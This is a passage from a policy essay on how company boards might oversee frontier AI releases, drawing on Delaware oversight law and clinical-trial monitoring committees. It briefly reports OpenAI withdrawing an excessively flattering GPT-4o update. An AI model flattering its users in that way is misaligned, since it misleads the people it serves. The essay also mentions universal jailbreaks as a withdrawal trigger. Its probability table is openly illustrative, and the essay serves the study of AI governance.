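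Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment for about eight weeks in early 2027. It looks more promising because it is meant to cover how test results inform OpenAI's decisions to release models, so it could show whether directors see those results in time to object.

### The duty to monitor

Stockholders of a Delaware corporation can sue directors who fail to watch for dangers that are central to its business. The duty comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's 1996 Caremark decision, and a company can't remove it in its charter. Stockholders bring the claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not to people its products have hurt.

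Stockholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company, but the judge in Caremark called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and courts have dismissed most such claims early. Stockholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors either made no real effort to set up a system for reporting risks to them or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Directors who considered the warnings carefully aren't liable under this theory, even if they then made a terrible decision.

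Courts have let a few claims proceed. In 2015, three people died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria from Blue Bell Creameries. The company's board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to go forward. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and that case settled for $237.5 million. In both cases, the judges thought safety was so central to the business that directors had to have their own way of hearing about it.

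Dangerous capabilities are probably as central to OpenAI and Anthropic as food safety is to an ice cream maker. But both companies have board committees and written reporting arrangements, so a stockholder would have trouble proving that no reporting system exists. Showing that directors ignored a warning would be easier. An Anthropic director notified of a confirmed breach of the safety policy would therefore have reason to ask what executives had done about it and to make sure the minutes recorded the question.

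Courts are also much more willing to blame directors for ignoring lawbreaking than for accepting a business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages, because judging such risks was part of running a bank. Courts might treat a dangerous but legal release the same way. SB 53 could help stockholders because a developer that breaks its published framework is breaking the law, and directors who knowingly allowed this would have a weaker defense.

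Stockholders can also ask to inspect a company's records if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. Since Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, it has mostly covered formal documents such as board minutes and the papers directors received. These would show whether a board had discussed a model before its release. Since November 2026, any investor who buys Anthropic's shares has been able to make such a request, although the company can contest it.

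Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing in their duty to balance profit against other interests. Delaware requires those suing to own together at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% would cost $10 billion, whereas a single wealthy investor could afford the $2 million minimum if the company were listed. People who own no shares can't bring this claim, even if a model has harmed them.

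OpenAI's company charter replaces this balancing on safety and security issues. Under the memorandum with California, the company's directors may consider only the mission on those issues, not the stockholders' financial interests. An investor would therefore struggle to sue them for holding back a profitable model on safety grounds. The Foundation has no stockholders, so if its SSC failed to use its power to halt releases, the attorneys general of Delaware and California would be the most likely to sue the committee's members.

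## Should a board approve releases in advance, or only be able to reverse them?

A board should probably vote in advance on the few releases that could do severe or irreversible harm, and keep the power to reverse the rest. If directors had to vote on every release, they would soon stop reading the files closely. If they could only reverse releases, they would often hear about a problem too late. Voting only when a set trigger is met avoids much of both problems, as long as the executives who want the release don't decide whether the trigger has been met.

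Few developers give their boards a clear role of either kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rated twelve developers in December 2025, gave nine of them 10% or less for board-level oversight of risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both scored 90%, although OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a decision executives have already made, while Naver's leaves the final decision to the board or its risk management committee.

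### The arithmetic

A board stops a bad release only if someone tells it about the release, it sees the problem, and it acts in time. Its chance of success is the product of the chances of these three steps.

Suppose directors can only reverse releases, and they hear about a bad one early enough 60% of the time. When they do, they see the problem half the time. In 40% of the cases where they see it, they meet, agree and get the model withdrawn before most of the harm is done. The chance that they withdraw a bad release in time is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%.

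Now suppose the release needs the directors' approval. Executives have to tell them about it, and fail to only when someone wrongly treats a release as minor, so the first chance rises to 95%. The second stays at 50%, because having a vote doesn't make test results easier to understand. The third rises to 90%, because the model stays unreleased while the directors deliberate. In the other 10% of cases, they see the problem and approve anyway. The combined chance is about 43%, more than three times as high.

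| Design | Board is told | Board sees the problem | Board acts in time | Chance of stopping a bad release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to reverse | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Approval of every major release | 95% | 50% | 90% | 43% |
| Approval when a trigger is met | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Notification with outside review | 90% | 80% | 40% | 29% |
| Approval with outside review | 95% | 80% | 90% | 68% |

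All these numbers are invented, and someone who thinks a board would act within hours of bad news would raise the third figure for reversal. But the middle column matters under every design. If outside reviewers raise the chance of seeing the problem from 50% to 80%, a reversal power gains about 7 percentage points and an approval right gains about 26, because a board with an approval right is better placed to act on the evidence.

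The table also leaves out the cost of holding up good releases, which is the main argument against voting on all of them.

### Voting on every major release

A company that ships an update every two weeks can't wait for a quarterly board meeting, but a committee of three or four directors could promise an answer within five working days of receiving a complete file. This would delay each model by up to a week without reducing the number the company could release in a year, because staff could work on the next model while the committee read. Anthropic chose to delay a training run by six weeks in 2026, so a company can accept a week's delay for an important model. The same delay is much harder to justify for a small fix.

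Clinical trials have a similar problem with speed. Many have a data monitoring committee, a small group of independent experts who review the results while the trial is running and advise its sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, on whether to continue. *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001), a draft from the FDA, the American drug regulator, warned that a committee may have little chance to contribute if a trial will finish quickly. Where a short trial raises serious safety concerns, the FDA wanted sponsors to be able to inform and convene the committee quickly.

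Rubber-stamping is a more serious objection to advance approval than delay. Directors who have approved twenty-nine harmless updates in a year are unlikely to read the thirtieth file with much suspicion. In the example above, their chance of spotting a problem would have to fall from 50% to about 14% before requiring approval for every release did worse than a power to reverse. That is a big fall, but it could happen when part-time directors have a thick file to read before a launch date.

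Requiring advance approval may also make staff less careful. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss bodies that companies set up to promote ethical behaviour, usually outside the board of directors. They point out that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the ethics board to do it, which would be particularly bad if that board could only do a quick sanity check. With a committee of directors, engineers might similarly let a doubtful result through because the committee will see it, while the committee assumes that the engineers would have stopped anything serious.

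Another objection is that directors who approve releases become managers. They then have a stake in defending the models they approved and find it awkward to blame the chief executive when one goes wrong. A company can limit this by letting a committee approve releases while the full board keeps the power to reverse them. Most of the directors who review a model after something goes wrong then won't have voted for it.

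The committee should also state which concern the executives have to meet and leave the solution to them. Experts on trial committees reached a similar position for a different reason. At the meeting that CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015) summarises, they agreed that a committee that has seen the results by treatment group should have no role in redesigning the trial, where its knowledge could bias the outcome. (CTTI, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, develops better practices for trials.)

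Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or a large required majority can bias a body towards inaction. If the board can only reverse releases, inaction leaves a dangerous model available. If it must approve them in advance, inaction holds back a safe one, perhaps only because a director is absent. After a few such delays, executives will look for ways to classify releases as minor to avoid a vote. An approval right therefore needs a low quorum and a deadline for holding the vote. A release should not count as approved if the deadline passes without a vote, because the board would then have only a veto.

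### Waiting for better evidence

The best argument for reversal is that directors know more after a release than before it. At launch they have only test results, but a month later they can also see what customers did with the model, including things nobody thought to test. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering GPT-4o update that a committee might well have approved after reading the test results.

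Commercial pressure is a reason to require approval in advance. Before a company announces a model, refusing to release it causes only some delay and frustration. After the launch, customers have built products on it and signed contracts, and the company may have promised investors the revenue. Directors who could easily have delayed the release by a month would now have to withdraw a model that works for nearly everybody. A company can reduce this pressure by agreeing before the launch what would make it withdraw the model.

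The power to reverse a release is of little use when the harm can't be undone. If a company publishes a model's weights, directors might have only hours before too many people have copies for the release to be reversed. If this cuts the chance of acting in time from 40% to 5%, the chance of stopping the release through reversal falls from 12% to 1.5%, while the chance under prior approval stays at 43%. This is a strong reason to require a board vote before publishing the weights of any frontier model, whatever rule the company uses for its hosted models.

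For a hosted model, the company can make reversal much more effective by expanding access in stages and scheduling a board review at each stage. Directors would then not have to rely on someone choosing to alert them. Clinical trials have used a similar approach for decades.

### How trials decide when to stop

In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal committees to monitor clinical trials. According to the FDA, they recognised that people closely involved in designing and running a trial may not be fully objective about warning signs in its results. The same concern applies at least as well to executives who have spent a year and a great deal of money on a model.

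Some trials set the conditions for stopping before they have any results. In a cancer trial described in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the committee reviews safety after 80, 160 and 240 patients have completed treatment. The trial stops after the first review if fewer than half of the patients in the experimental group complete the planned surgery and heated chemotherapy, or if the rate of major complications is at least 20% higher in that group.

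In *PrEvention of posttraumatic contractuRes with Ketotifen 2 (PERK 2)*, a trial of a drug for joint stiffness after injury, the committee must recommend stopping if any of three limits is passed. One limit is passed if one group has more than three times as many patients who lose useful movement in the joint as the other. An AI company could similarly require its committee to recommend withdrawing a model if, for example, outside testers found a universal jailbreak that staff couldn't fix within a week.

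The committee usually only recommends, though. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020), its advice isn't binding, and the sponsor, not the committee, can stop a trial. The FDA's newer draft guidance also has the committee recommend whether to continue, modify or stop a trial, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024). In the cancer trial, a steering committee makes the final decision.

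The European Medicines Agency expects sponsors who reject a data monitoring committee's advice to justify and document the refusal. Recruitment may be paused while the committee considers whether to recommend stopping a trial. If it recommends stopping, the two sides should try hard to agree, if necessary by meeting in private with outside experts and senior managers who are independent of the trial. If the sponsor still rejects the recommendation, the agency strongly advises it to tell the ethics committee and the regulator, and the monitoring committee may see no choice but to go to either body itself.

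Evidence on how often sponsors follow advice to stop is limited. Committee members who took part in the survey and focus groups behind the CTTI meeting reported that sponsors almost always accept their recommendations. But the members were describing their own influence, and their answer covers all recommendations, most of which are presumably to continue the trial. Some experts at the meeting worried that regulators would never hear about a sponsor that ignored its committee.

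*The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 1,772 trials from eight leading medical journals. Of the 586 that reported looking at results partway through, 129 stopped early: 53 because the treatment was clearly working, 28 because continuing was futile, 22 because of harm and 26 for other reasons. The review didn't measure how often sponsors rejected advice, and 116 of the 586 trial reports didn't mention a data monitoring committee. Trials that stop early may also never be published, so the true share that stop early could be higher.

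Still, more than a fifth of the trials stopped early, and nearly 4% stopped for harm, so regular review doesn't have to become rubber-stamping. By this standard, an AI committee that asked for a delay once in every twenty-five releases would be behaving normally, and nobody would need to treat the request as a crisis.

However, trial committees have better access to results than directors of AI companies do. They see which treatment is doing better while the sponsor generally doesn't, and the FDA prefers that somebody independent of the sponsor prepare the analysis. At an AI company, the executives get the test results first and decide what to pass on. To copy the medical arrangement, a company would have to let outside evaluators send their results to the committee and management at the same time.

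### Advice without a vote

Medicine's experience is the best argument for notification backed by outside review. Under this design, the company tells directors about every major release, and independent experts review the evidence and report what they find, but executives still decide. Part-time directors don't have to judge cyberattack tests they aren't qualified to assess, and responsibility stays with the people who know the model best.

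Advice works in medicine partly because other bodies have stronger powers. An ethics committee or regulator may be able to stop a trial, and the sponsor will usually want a regulator's approval to sell the drug. American AI companies don't need a regulator's permission to release a model, so executives who ignore advice risk much less.

Schuett and colleagues recount that in 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for drones armed with Tasers for use in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which drew attention to the problem but left the company with almost no ethics board.

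A company can make an outside board's decisions binding by contract. Schuett and colleagues think binding boards are probably more effective, but they expect many companies to oppose giving up that much power. Even a binding board can't physically stop a release. If the company ignores its decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract. When they wrote, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, was the only AI ethics board they found whose decisions were binding.

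They also suggest a compromise in which the company's directors could overrule the outside body if they reach the same voting majority as it did. If 80% of the outside experts voted against a release, 80% of the directors would have to vote to go ahead. This suits frontier models rather well, because the experts judge the danger and the directors have to take responsibility, by name, for rejecting that judgement.

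Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, proposing a team inside each laboratory with employee-level access, paid from a pooled fund so that no laboratory pays its own inspectors. The team would take a concern to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the top, somebody who doesn't report to the chief executive could halt any action on a short published list. They think a company could start this by contract, but that the arrangement would need legislation to last.

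### Choosing the trigger

Requiring approval only when a release meets a trigger resembles how medicine decides which trials need a monitoring committee. The FDA recommends one for controlled trials that measure deaths or serious illness, and considers it unnecessary for many others. Between 2007 and 2013, only a quarter of industry-sponsored trials in the middle and late phases of testing had one, according to figures that CTTI's experts discussed. If an AI company sent its board committee, say, six models a year instead of thirty, directors would have time to read each file properly.

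Williams and Freund proposed a rule of this kind for Anthropic, requiring board approval above a certain level of capability. Anthropic's existing rule requires its board and trust to approve some Risk Reports because of marginal risk. Its trigger is weaker because it depends on how executives describe their own reasoning.

If the trigger sends 80% of bad releases to a vote, the board stops 36% of them, which is most of what it would stop by voting on every release. If executives can argue that the trigger doesn't apply, so that it catches only half of bad releases, the board stops 22.5%. Being able to reverse releases that get through adds a few percentage points in either case.

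The best triggers are therefore facts that require no interpretation. A company could require a board vote before it first publishes a model's weights, before it releases a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or before it first lets agents work outside an isolated environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues list similar actions among those a supervisor should be able to halt.

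Simple triggers will miss some dangerous models, such as a small one trained specifically to find security flaws. *Data monitoring committees*, a specialist panel's recommendations for clinical trials, similarly warns that overly rigid procedures can compromise a committee's independence, and prefers charters that set out principles. An AI company could let any two committee members, or the head of safety, call for a vote on a release that no trigger covers. Executives could add models to the list of those that need a vote, but not remove any.

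### Making the power visible

Requiring a board to approve releases in advance creates a record of each decision. If the board can only reverse releases and never does, there is no record, so outsiders can't tell whether the directors reviewed each model and were satisfied or never looked at all.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose writing the record of a decision before the company acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still undo it, and what happened afterwards. The public would get a summary that leaves out the sensitive evidence, and also the challengers' names so that a junior employee could object safely. Anyone who overrode a warning would be named.

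The number of decisions that changed after a committee challenged them seems more informative than the number it stopped, since a committee that gets safeguards improved early may never need to stop anything. Executives could inflate the first number by submitting rough plans and accepting trivial corrections, so the company should also publish what kind of change each challenge led to.

OpenAI's committee has kept its proceedings confidential. Some confidentiality is reasonable, but a medical trial shows that a committee's decisions can be disclosed without revealing anything sensitive. The published protocol for *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a study of when to stop antibiotics, states that its committee recommended continuing after its first two meetings, in May 2023 and October 2025, but gives no interim results. An AI company could publish the date of each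 review and whether the committee approved the model, asked for changes or refused. If announcing a refusal would point attackers to an unfixed weakness, the company could delay the announcement until the weakness was fixed.

*A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* found that clinical trials in children reported what these committees did inconsistently and incompletely. It proposes that every trial publish at least the members' names and training, whether they are independent of the sponsor, and what their task is. AI companies usually name their directors, but they rarely publish what their board committees reviewed or when.

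A company can also test a power it has not yet needed to use, with an independent observer present, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend. Directors could order the withdrawal of a minor model without warning the staff who run it, and have the observer time the withdrawal and note who hesitated. This would show which managers act on a board order, and whether anyone has the authority and passwords to carry it out on a weekend.
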